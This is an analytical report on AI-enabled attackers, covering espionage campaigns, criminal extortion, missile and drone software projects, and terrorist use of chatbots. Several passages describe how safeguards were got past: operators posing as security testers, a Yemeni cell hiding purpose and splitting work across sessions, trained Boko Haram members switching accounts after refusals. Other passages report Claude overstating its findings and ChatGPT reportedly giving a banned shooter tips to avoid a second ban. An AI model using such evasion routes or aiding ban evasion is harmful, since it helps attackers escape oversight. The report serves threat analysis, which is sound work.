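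Their main evidence is one case, the state-sponsored espionage campaign GTG-1002, which scored 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The case shows convincingly that counting techniques can miss a very dangerous attacker. But it is unclear how much of the score came from orchestration, because the campaign also earned points for its clear intent and real victims. Guru and colleagues did not grade orchestration across the 832 accounts, so there is no correlation to compare with the 0.28 for skill.

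The Chinese-speaking hacker's campaign supports their argument, because someone who had to approve each step could hardly have attacked so many websites so quickly. Anthropic expects the type of scaffolding to remain useful for telling high-risk attackers from the rest after other signs have faded. It may still help show how dangerous an attacker is, but it will be much less useful for working out who the attacker is, or how skilled, once anyone can install the same software. Cairn, the scaffolding used in this campaign, is free to download.

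Orchestration is also easier for an AI provider to see than for the victim's security team. The provider can see an agent's requests arriving one after another with no person in between, while the security team sees only the resulting actions and has to guess from their speed and pattern whether a model chose them.

### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 per cent in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but the mix changed. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose 8.9 per cent and automated data theft rose 6.2 per cent, while tool and malware development fell 12 per cent and phishing fell 8.6 per cent. Guru and colleagues think that attackers, including some with low or moderate skill, were moving from preparation to live break-ins.

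They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at spotting activity inside a victim's network, more of it would appear in the later accounts even if users behaved as before. Anthropic could check this by applying its detection methods from early 2025 to the later accounts and counting how many those methods would have missed.

Better models could also have raised the scores. The vulnerability part measures how well the model can help with the requested harm, so the same request could score higher after an upgrade. That would reflect a real increase in danger, but not necessarily a change in the attackers.

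The size of the jump also depends on where Anthropic drew the line between low and medium risk, because a small rise in the average score can put many more accounts above it. Since so few accounts rated high or critical, nearly all of the change must have been from low to medium. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, an average rise of about 6 points would be enough to move the share above the line from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent. Anthropic has not published the actual spread of scores.

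Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They may well be right, but a set of accounts chosen for their detail can't show it. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers, since one attacker can open several accounts and a group can share one. The study also leaves out attackers who escaped Anthropic's detection or used only another company's model.

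### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has described less change than Anthropic has, mostly in earlier reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, found that attackers were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use it to work more efficiently and make fewer mistakes. In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that attackers typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used different models at different stages.

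Attackers' use of several models is a problem for Anthropic's figures too. If someone plans an attack with one company's model and carries it out with another's, each company sees only part of the operation and may underrate it. The Mexican attacker, for example, used both Claude and GPT-4.1.

OpenAI's reports consist of case studies, so they can't show what proportion of attackers behave in a particular way. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, its October 2026 report, covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign, so it adds little to what the company had already reported about hacking.

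Google's account has changed much more. In February, Google (2026) wrote that in late 2025 attackers had achieved "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described use on an industrial scale, based on break-ins investigated by its subsidiary Mandiant, misuse of its Gemini models and its own research. SiliconANGLE reports that the May edition documented the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Verizon's analysis of familiar techniques could easily miss such a case, since ATT&CK classifies the type of attack and not whether the flaw is new.

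As of September, Google had seen people do less of the work in attacks, but had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. ITPro describes one criminal who used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Google compared the scale and speed to those of larger groups with more resources, which poses the same challenge to using sophistication as a signal that Anthropic describes. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that state-sponsored groups as well as criminals were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks.

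Google was more emphatic by mid-November, when its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The accompanying report described attackers moving from basic prompts to systems of several agents. Anthropic's data end in March 2026, so they miss this change. Orchestration may already be too common to distinguish the few most dangerous attackers. Google's reports do not show whether it is, because they describe notable activity without giving the share of attackers involved. Google also sells security products, and its November announcement promotes one of them.

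### What shows up in actual breaches

Verizon's own data start from the victims and cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, whether or not the attacker used AI. If AI had made attackers much more successful with a particular method, that method should have become more common among these breaches.

Phishing made up 44 per cent of the techniques for getting into a network that Anthropic's banned users wanted help with, yet it was the first step in only 16 per cent of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI may improve weaker groups' English without making their messages much more effective. The 16 per cent figure is a share, however, so the number of phishing attacks could have grown along with every other kind. It also leaves out fraud against private individuals, where a convincing message may matter more.

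The share of breaches that began with an attack on a software flaw rose from 20 to 31 per cent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, links this rise to AI shortening attacks from months to hours. The report itself points to another cause. Even without AI, attackers would have found more unfixed flaws, because the typical organisation had 16 flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, up from 11 a year earlier, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43.

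The security firm CrowdStrike found that attacks involving AI rose 89 per cent in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* reports a 56 per cent increase in AI-driven attacks, led by deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. Neither percentage shows how common such attacks are, because an 89 per cent rise could mean going from 1 attack in 100 to about 2, or from 40 in 100 to about 76. Both increases could also have occurred without any new attackers, if existing criminals adopted AI or investigators became better at recognising it.

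CrowdStrike's measure of speed is more informative. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others, 65 per cent faster than in 2024. If that means a 65 per cent increase in speed, the 2024 average was about 48 minutes. CrowdStrike also reports that the average time has fallen by roughly 70 per cent since 2021, which puts that year's average at about 97 minutes. On those figures, around 70 per cent of the reduction came before 2025, when AI agents were much less capable, so AI can explain only part of it.

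The data on malware are harder to reconcile. Two thirds of Anthropic's banned users wanted help making malware, but CrowdStrike estimates that 82 per cent of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders used stolen passwords and legitimate software. Verizon found malware in 63 per cent of breaches, partly because its data include so much ransomware. Each company sees a different set of attacks, so the most common request to an AI model is not necessarily the most common method in successful break-ins.

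None of these counts measures how many attackers were previously unknown. Verizon attributes most breaches by outsiders to organised criminals and close to 15 per cent to state-affiliated groups, but this doesn't show that known organisations still dominate. Verizon calls criminals organised if they work in a systematic, repeatable way, whatever their number, so the category could include one person with a well-run set of AI agents.

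## States, criminal groups and weapons programmes that were already known

Groups that monitors already track usually have skilled people, so AI seldom gives them an entirely new ability and mostly saves them time and staff. They can also do more with AI's help than a lone beginner can, because they have equipment, chosen targets and a use for what they steal. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own users, so it covers only groups that used Claude and were caught. Anthropic gives each group a label beginning with GTG, followed by a number.

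### State espionage

The GTG-1002 campaign received the maximum risk score in the study by Guru and colleagues. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

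The operators picked the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms running defensive tests. Copies of Claude Code then explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes on the task. Copying and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to 20 minutes of a person's. On those figures, each task needed a person for only 3 to 5 per cent of the time, so one operator could in principle have supervised about 20 at once. The real number was probably lower, because the operators had to check Claude's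 findings. Claude often overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thinks the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also said that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had to do. A state could supply the skilled labour this required, but few beginners could have done so in 2025. Free software of this kind, such as Cairn, has since lowered that barrier.

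The group also seems to have handed its access to other teams, which a lone attacker does not have. Those teams could keep spying on the victims after the first intrusion had met its goals.

Outside experts questioned how much AI had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. If Beaumont is right, AI may have made the attacks faster, but it did not produce a new kind of attack. He also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to search for, and Klein replied that the company had shared them privately.

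Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard software, or how often people had intervened. The figure of ten people is still Anthropic's judgement. Some coverage also overstated the results. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number it had targeted.

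A Russian operator, GTG-20006, used AI agents to keep a custom toolkit working after defenders had learned to recognise it. The agents checked whether security products had flagged any of the malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until it was no longer flagged. The operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking group.

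Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded. The method also works best against defences that look for known files. An intruder who wants a whole mailbox has to copy it whatever software they use, and defenders can watch for the copying.

The operator planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole mail from at least eight of them. The operator also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. To reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers while they travelled, the operator compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft described the same hotel method in July 2026, so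 that part of the case doesn't rest on Anthropic's account alone. A state at war with Ukraine would already have a use for the drone files, while a hobbyist would have to find a buyer.

### Criminals with a way to get paid

AI mostly made the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks together as GTG-50014, faster. In one breach of a business software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another operation, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic describes AI as making an existing type of crime larger in scale and more harmful.

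The AI also supplied some knowledge that the affiliates lacked. They often did not understand a victim's systems and left the details to the AI, much as the Mexican attacker did with an unfamiliar login system. Anthropic thinks that an unusual setup, which used to slow down even an experienced intruder, now offers little protection.

The affiliates also had ways to make money from what they stole, unlike the attacker in Addis Ababa, who had no known buyer. After taking more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, they published the material online to press for a ransom. One affiliate ran an online shop for stolen card details. Another claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims' bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report security flaws. Anthropic does not say what ransoms the victims paid, so the extra profit from AI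 is unknown.

Attackers who reached more targets did not always get deeper access. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier sought at least $1.5 million for data stolen from one victim, found a way into one AI company and tried it on about thirty more in four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed.

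### Weapons programmes

Weapons work needs hardware as well as software, which makes the gap between what organisations and individuals can do much larger. Anthropic describes four groups that used Claude to build weapons software, and says all of them already had access to the hardware and expertise in it.

A cell in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) had three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a missile in flight. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting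 the work between sessions.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours its members were asking Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. But they had already built simulation tools that run offline, so they could keep using them after their accounts were banned.

Akash Shah's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (GNET, 2026) treats the cell as part of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the area. This inference is reasonable, since developing and firing rockets there would be hard without Houthi consent, but Anthropic does not name an organisation. Shah calls this the first public case on this scale of a non-state group using a commercial coding agent instead of an engineering team to improve a ballistic missile's range and precision. The evidence that the cell attempted this is stronger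 than the evidence that it succeeded. The long range was only a goal, and the rocket in the one reported test seems not to have worked.

If the cell was Houthi, it belonged to an organisation with years of missile experience. CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, described Houthi hits and near misses on ships 300 to 600 kilometres away as significant feats of marksmanship. That was in 2024, well before the activity in Anthropic's report. But much of the hardware came from Iran, and a group can fire a supplied missile accurately without being able to write guidance software for a new one. The cell may therefore have gained a skill it lacked, even though the wider movement was already dangerous.

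The need for imported hardware also limits how much the software can help. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone parts that investigators examined after seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Houthis still need imported parts at every level to assemble weapons at home. Intercepting shipments would therefore slow such a programme whatever AI it used. But a movement that lost its supplier might have more reason to design its own weapons, which would make AI more useful to it.

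Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives some idea of how well current models write guidance software. In one test, models wrote code to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. In each trial, the model had 12 launches and could study the results and change its code between them.

| Model | Parked, highly visible car | Car moving at road speed | All nine settings |
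|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. The results are estimates of capability, since a simulation leaves out many of the things that go wrong with a real aircraft. A model can also crash 12 simulated drones and learn from each one without losing any hardware, whereas the Yemeni cell had to build and fire a rocket to get its result. An organisation with a workshop and a test range can keep going after several such failures, which few individuals could. Anthropic likewise expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

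Kimi K3 did badly here, but it matters to monitors because anyone can download it and run it out of a provider's sight.

### Groups between the classes

The operators in Changsha (GTG-10007) resembled a state unit in some ways. Their AI agents searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, even when the operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in one month, and the group used its own laboratory to confirm others in a major security product. Another thirteen agents collected public documents on a schedule from sources including US military and government websites.

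Other details fit a state unit less well. Anthropic found that the group aimed its automated work at targets around the world, but all of its hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China. A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to do that, though a contractor or students who were practising might. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operation as the work of two undergraduates, but Anthropic identified two students among several operators.

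The two students were not novices either, since they were enrolled in a school of computer and communication engineering. They resemble the trained individual in the attack-chain example, whom nobody has a reason to watch. Their university or a future employer might have noticed their skill, but skill in a computing student is no cause for alarm.

The drone team (GTG-27005) is just as hard to classify. From May 2026, this small group in Russia used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine, tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with the software.

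Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers rather than part of the Russian state. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance work. But the team had ties to a regional university and claimed funding from the defence ministry and two other Russian state programmes. Anthropic could not verify the funding claim. If it is true, the Russian state already knew about the team, while foreign monitors had little reason to notice it.

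GNET presents the Yemeni cell and the drone team as two unrelated non-state groups that both used AI to make up for a shortage of specialists, and suggests they may be part of a wider pattern. The description fits the Yemeni cell better, because the drone team had links to a research centre and may have had specialists but wanted to work faster. Two hand-picked cases are also weak evidence for a pattern.

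### How the gains differ

| Group | What it already had | Main gain from AI | Furthest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state espionage | Skilled developers, other teams to take over access | Many intrusions at once | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | A custom toolkit, a wartime use for the data | Quick replacement of detected tools | Mail from at least eight organisations; drone software |
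| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | A routine for extortion, places to sell data | Theft in hours | Data from thousands of one supplier's customers |
| GTG-10007, operators in Changsha | Computing and security training | Constant search for new flaws | Unknown flaws confirmed in a laboratory; stolen student data |
| GTG-87001, cell in Yemen | Rockets and knowledge of hardware | Software engineering | A test firing that appears to have failed |
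| GTG-27005, Russian drone team | Programmers, ties to a university | Code for a complete system | Simulation, and code on real circuit boards |

In computer attacks, AI let both organisations and individuals handle many targets at once. The individuals in the case reports more often did things they apparently could not have done alone, such as writing the attack code. A human team could have done most of what the spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates did with AI, but more slowly and at greater cost. The attack-chain models predict this pattern of small relative and large absolute uplift.

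The cases also give some reason to doubt one of those models, in which Murray and colleagues' simulated experts predicted that AI would mislead skilled spies and slow them down. GTG-1002 did have to deal with false results, but still used AI for most of the work, and GTG-20006 built AI into every stage of its operations. Professionals would probably not have relied on AI so heavily if it had taken more time than it saved. However, no trial has compared such teams with and without AI, so the size of the gain is unknown.

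In weapons work the gap between organisations and individuals is wider. None of Anthropic's six weapons cases, which include two about procurement and intelligence, involved a lone amateur. The company chose the cases, so amateurs may well have tried too, but even good guidance software is of little use to someone who has no weapon to install it in. For organisations that have the hardware, AI also saves a lot of office work. A user who apparently worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, then had it critique the draft as a hostile reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version.

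Surveillance agencies have saved labour in the same way. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to one office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month. Klein said that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but does not change whom governments target.

A case from Mali is an exception to the rule that AI mainly saves states labour. According to Anthropic, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the national intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. A large intelligence service could have assigned its own engineers to such a project, but a smaller one may not be able to build a system like this without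 AI. Known organisations can therefore also gain new abilities from AI.

### Connecting an account to an organisation

An intelligence service may know a group well and still be unable to recognise its members among millions of AI users. People in the weapons and espionage cases used private networks to hide their location, bought access through resellers or claimed to be someone else. The user who drafted the anti-torpedo proposal posed as a manufacturer in the US defence industry. ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist used stolen API keys to hide their identities. The affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks.

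Known organisations leave a different kind of evidence because they have habits and a history. Anthropic connected GTG-1002 to China partly because its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Monitors could make these comparisons only because they had records of earlier campaigns, which would not exist for a first-time attacker.

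An AI company sometimes needs outside information to recognise a known group among its users. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The investigators knew about the organisation, but only Anthropic could see its account.

The drone team's accounts show that a provider may see little sign of a weapons project. Eight of the nine accounts looked like those of freelance programmers doing ordinary work. Only the ninth gave a reason to examine the others, and a more careful team could have spread the weapons work thinly across all nine.

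Even a correct identification may come too late to remove the capability an attacker has gained. The Yemeni cell has its offline simulator. The Malian platform runs local models on local computers, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. A Chinese military researcher who built software for planning attacks on air defences was already running a second model on an internal network. Organisations with their own computers and staff can keep using what AI helped them build. An individual who depends on a commercial agent for every step may have to stop when the provider cuts off access.

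### Whether capabilities have levelled

Anthropic goes further, concluding from its computer attack cases that AI has levelled the playing field between state and non-state attackers, and that the main difference between them is now intent rather than sophistication. It cites a lone activist (GTG-50029), a criminal crew (GTG-50014) and a state spy (GTG-20006), who all used agents to run campaigns against many victims, work that would once have taken teams. Free attack frameworks support the argument, since anyone can download scaffolding similar to what state groups built for themselves.

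The cases show that the three attackers worked in similar ways, but not that they were equally capable. The activist developed an attack on a new flaw in WordPress. The Russian operator had malware for computers and both main kinds of phone, and reached travelling officials through their hotels' Wi-Fi. Both are impressive, but the Russian operation required more preparation and a wider range of tools. A fair test would set both kinds of attacker against the same well-defended target, whereas real attackers choose different targets.

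AI is even less likely to equalise attackers' capabilities outside computing. The Yemeni cell could use the same Claude models as a Chinese arms manufacturer, but it did not have the manufacturer's factories.

Intent is also a poor way to tell attackers apart. Spies and extortionists both steal passwords and copy databases, and monitors may not be able to tell which is which until the intruder demands money or quietly keeps reading the mail. The operators in Changsha could have been working for the state, for a contractor or for themselves. In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic writes that sophisticated users can hide their intent and that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. If so, skill at concealment still separates the two classes, and monitors who sort users by visible intent will mostly catch those who hide it badly.

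Few independent analysts have tested the claim. CyberScoop repeated it in September without quoting anyone outside the company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's article *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* agrees that past signs of capability may no longer reliably classify attackers. But it was responding to Anthropic's earlier study of banned accounts and did not examine a separate set of attacks. Google's findings on criminals support the idea that AI is levelling attackers' speed and scale, but provide less evidence about depth.

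Analysts have disagreed about intent even in the best-documented state case. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with its own private models had little reason to use Claude, where an American company was likely to notice. She suggested that GTG-1002 wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. Klein thought the targets closely matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, which points to ordinary espionage. Both accept that a state was behind the campaign.

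## Terrorist groups and lone attackers

Most terrorist violence is much simpler than building a guided rocket. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks over the past decade. AI has less to improve in simple methods, but far more people can attempt them. Outsiders learn about groups mostly from propaganda and former members, while evidence on lone attackers comes from police, lawsuits and journalists after an attack.

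### Islamic State's advice and training

In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke traced Islamic State's interest in AI through its online channels. Supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023, and that August an unofficial outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued over whether AI was permissible, and some later videos blurred the presenter's face. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then retracted the phrase, possibly because other jihadists had ridiculed it.

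The magazine offered little practical advice. It covered privacy, translation and media work, and suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business, but it did not discuss attacks. Supporters in the group's chatrooms did discuss them, and some were trying out chatbots for help with explosives or hacking. Broekaert and Clarke found much more talk than demonstrated results. They still take the chatrooms seriously because Islamic State's supporters have often tried a technology before the group's official outlets endorsed it.

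In-person training seems to have been more useful. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Those from its Islamic State faction told her that foreign operatives came repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders to use AI and get past its refusals. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that Islamic State supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions.

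If these accounts are right, Islamic State was training commanders in the field while its supporters were still arguing about newsreaders. Analysts who relied on what the group published would have missed the training. A GNET article, for instance, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging "with little sophistication".

### The Boko Haram interviews

Boko Haram is a well-known organisation. Its insurgency has led to about 43,000 deaths, and it has two rival factions, only one of which belongs to Islamic State. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria and published her study in July 2026. She said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the movement for almost a decade and that people needed a lot of trust before they would talk.

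Her interviewees said both factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The factions used these tools to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, design bombs, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. Each faction had its own AI teams, of five to 20 people according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a team member, who sent back answers.

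When a model refused, trained members tried again, changed accounts or switched to another model. In separate tests by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused only 57 per cent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. The next section explains why safeguards are weaker for conventional weapons than for biological ones.

Former members believed that AI had made them more effective. One said it had helped make the group's bombs more powerful. Another said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned from AI that 20 was sometimes enough. But the losses alone would have given commanders good reason to try smaller units. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

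Even good advice can be far from a working technique. The Islamic State faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear the trenches around fortified bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former fighter told Juelich that trial and error can kill you and that AI gives you accuracy, but in this case the group needed both AI and trial and error. It also had other fighters who could continue after those deaths, which a lone attacker would not have.

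The basic account is credible. Members of rival factions, trained by different contacts, described similar arrangements. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported early findings from his own research.

Juelich's study has the usual weaknesses of research based on memory. The interviewees had all left the group, she reached them through trust she had built herself, and some may have exaggerated their accounts of a subject that obviously interested her. Since so few members could use the tools, some interviewees were probably describing them second-hand. The AI companies' records could confirm or contradict much of what they said. OpenAI and Anthropic described their safeguards in their replies to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but they neither confirmed nor contradicted the accounts.

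Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025, and the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. The date of the AI use matters more, and ASIS International places that use mainly in 2024. The companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then. Their models have also become far more capable, so the interviews are a poor guide to what the group could do with AI now.

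The study is therefore good evidence that a terrorist group organised itself around AI, and much weaker evidence that AI made its attacks deadlier.

### Whether small gains matter

Sceptics such as Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect the effects of AI to be cumulative rather than revolutionary because of how terrorist groups behave. Their CSIS brief describes these groups as cautious organisations for which failure can be fatal. A new type of bomb may fail to explode and waste scarce materials, and testing it gives the security services more chances to notice. Attacks with guns or vehicles already produce the fear the groups want.

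Broekaert and Clarke similarly conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks worse but only moderately raises the severity of the likely ones. They also stress practical skill, which people learn by doing. Islamic State's engineers in Iraq and Syria made car bombs more lethal through years of trial and error. The quality of the bombs declined towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had died. A chatbot could provide some of their knowledge but not their practical experience.

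The Boko Haram interviews support the sceptics on methods, since the group used AI for bombs, motorcycles and small-unit attacks, all of which it could have attempted anyway. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) reports a similar view from Klein, who says that AI makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. But the sceptics seem to have underestimated how quickly a group would adopt AI. Even an organisation too cautious to rely on an untested weapon in an attack may be quick to try a chatbot, because it costs little and can be dropped if it does not help.

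The main reply to the sceptics is that modest improvements compound, which both pairs of authors accept. CSIS notes that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics. If an attack requires four steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, it will succeed 24 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance for each step to 75 per cent, the attack will succeed 32 per cent of the time, so the same number of attempts will produce about a third more successful attacks.

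AI cannot keep an attacker calm, so one of those steps might not improve. If that step still succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the whole attack would succeed 30 per cent of the time, and most of the gain would remain. The argument fails only if most plots fail for reasons that better information would not fix. Settling this would require sorting a large set of failed plots by cause, which nobody seems to have done.

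Small gains also matter more to insurgencies than to lone attackers. An insurgency that carries out many attacks a year benefits each time and can learn from each attack. A lone attacker usually gets one attempt, so a gain of six or eight percentage points may make no visible difference in any single case. Across thousands of potential attackers, that gain could still lead to more deaths, but investigators would struggle to detect the effect.

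Some attackers fall between terrorist groups and lone attackers. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed charges over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. According to CSIS, the charge sheet reportedly alleges that the main suspect, who was linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build an explosive rocket. Novices in the Active Site trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, so an investigator would need to know what the suspect learned from each source before attributing the result to AI.

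### The Las Vegas bombing

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, according to Fortune (2025). The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion* reports that six other people were injured.

Police found that the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber had consulted ChatGPT in the days before the attack. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. He also asked how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer".

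ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time, but there is little sign that it let him do something he could not have done otherwise. Several of his questions were about shops and laws, which a search engine could have answered. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given information already available online and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. Livelsberger was also a highly decorated soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he already had experience with weapons. Only a comparison of ChatGPT's full answers with an ordinary search could rule out that it gave him a new capability.

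The case raises more concern about monitoring than about uplift. *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* reports that Livelsberger kept a log of supposed surveillance, but officials said that nobody was watching or investigating him and that he had no criminal record. He resembles the trained individual in the attack-chain example, except that the state trained him. His questions to ChatGPT were among the few signs of his plans, and most would have looked harmless on their own. There is no public indication that OpenAI noticed them before the attack.

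### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account but did not tell the police before the attack. Broekaert and Clarke cite a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about the shooter months before the attack, and they say the company failed to act appropriately on the chat logs it had flagged.

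The ban did not end the shooter's use of ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot reportedly gave tips that helped the shooter avoid a second ban. A ban without a referral can leave the public worse informed, because the company closes the one account it knows is dangerous and nobody outside the company learns about the person.

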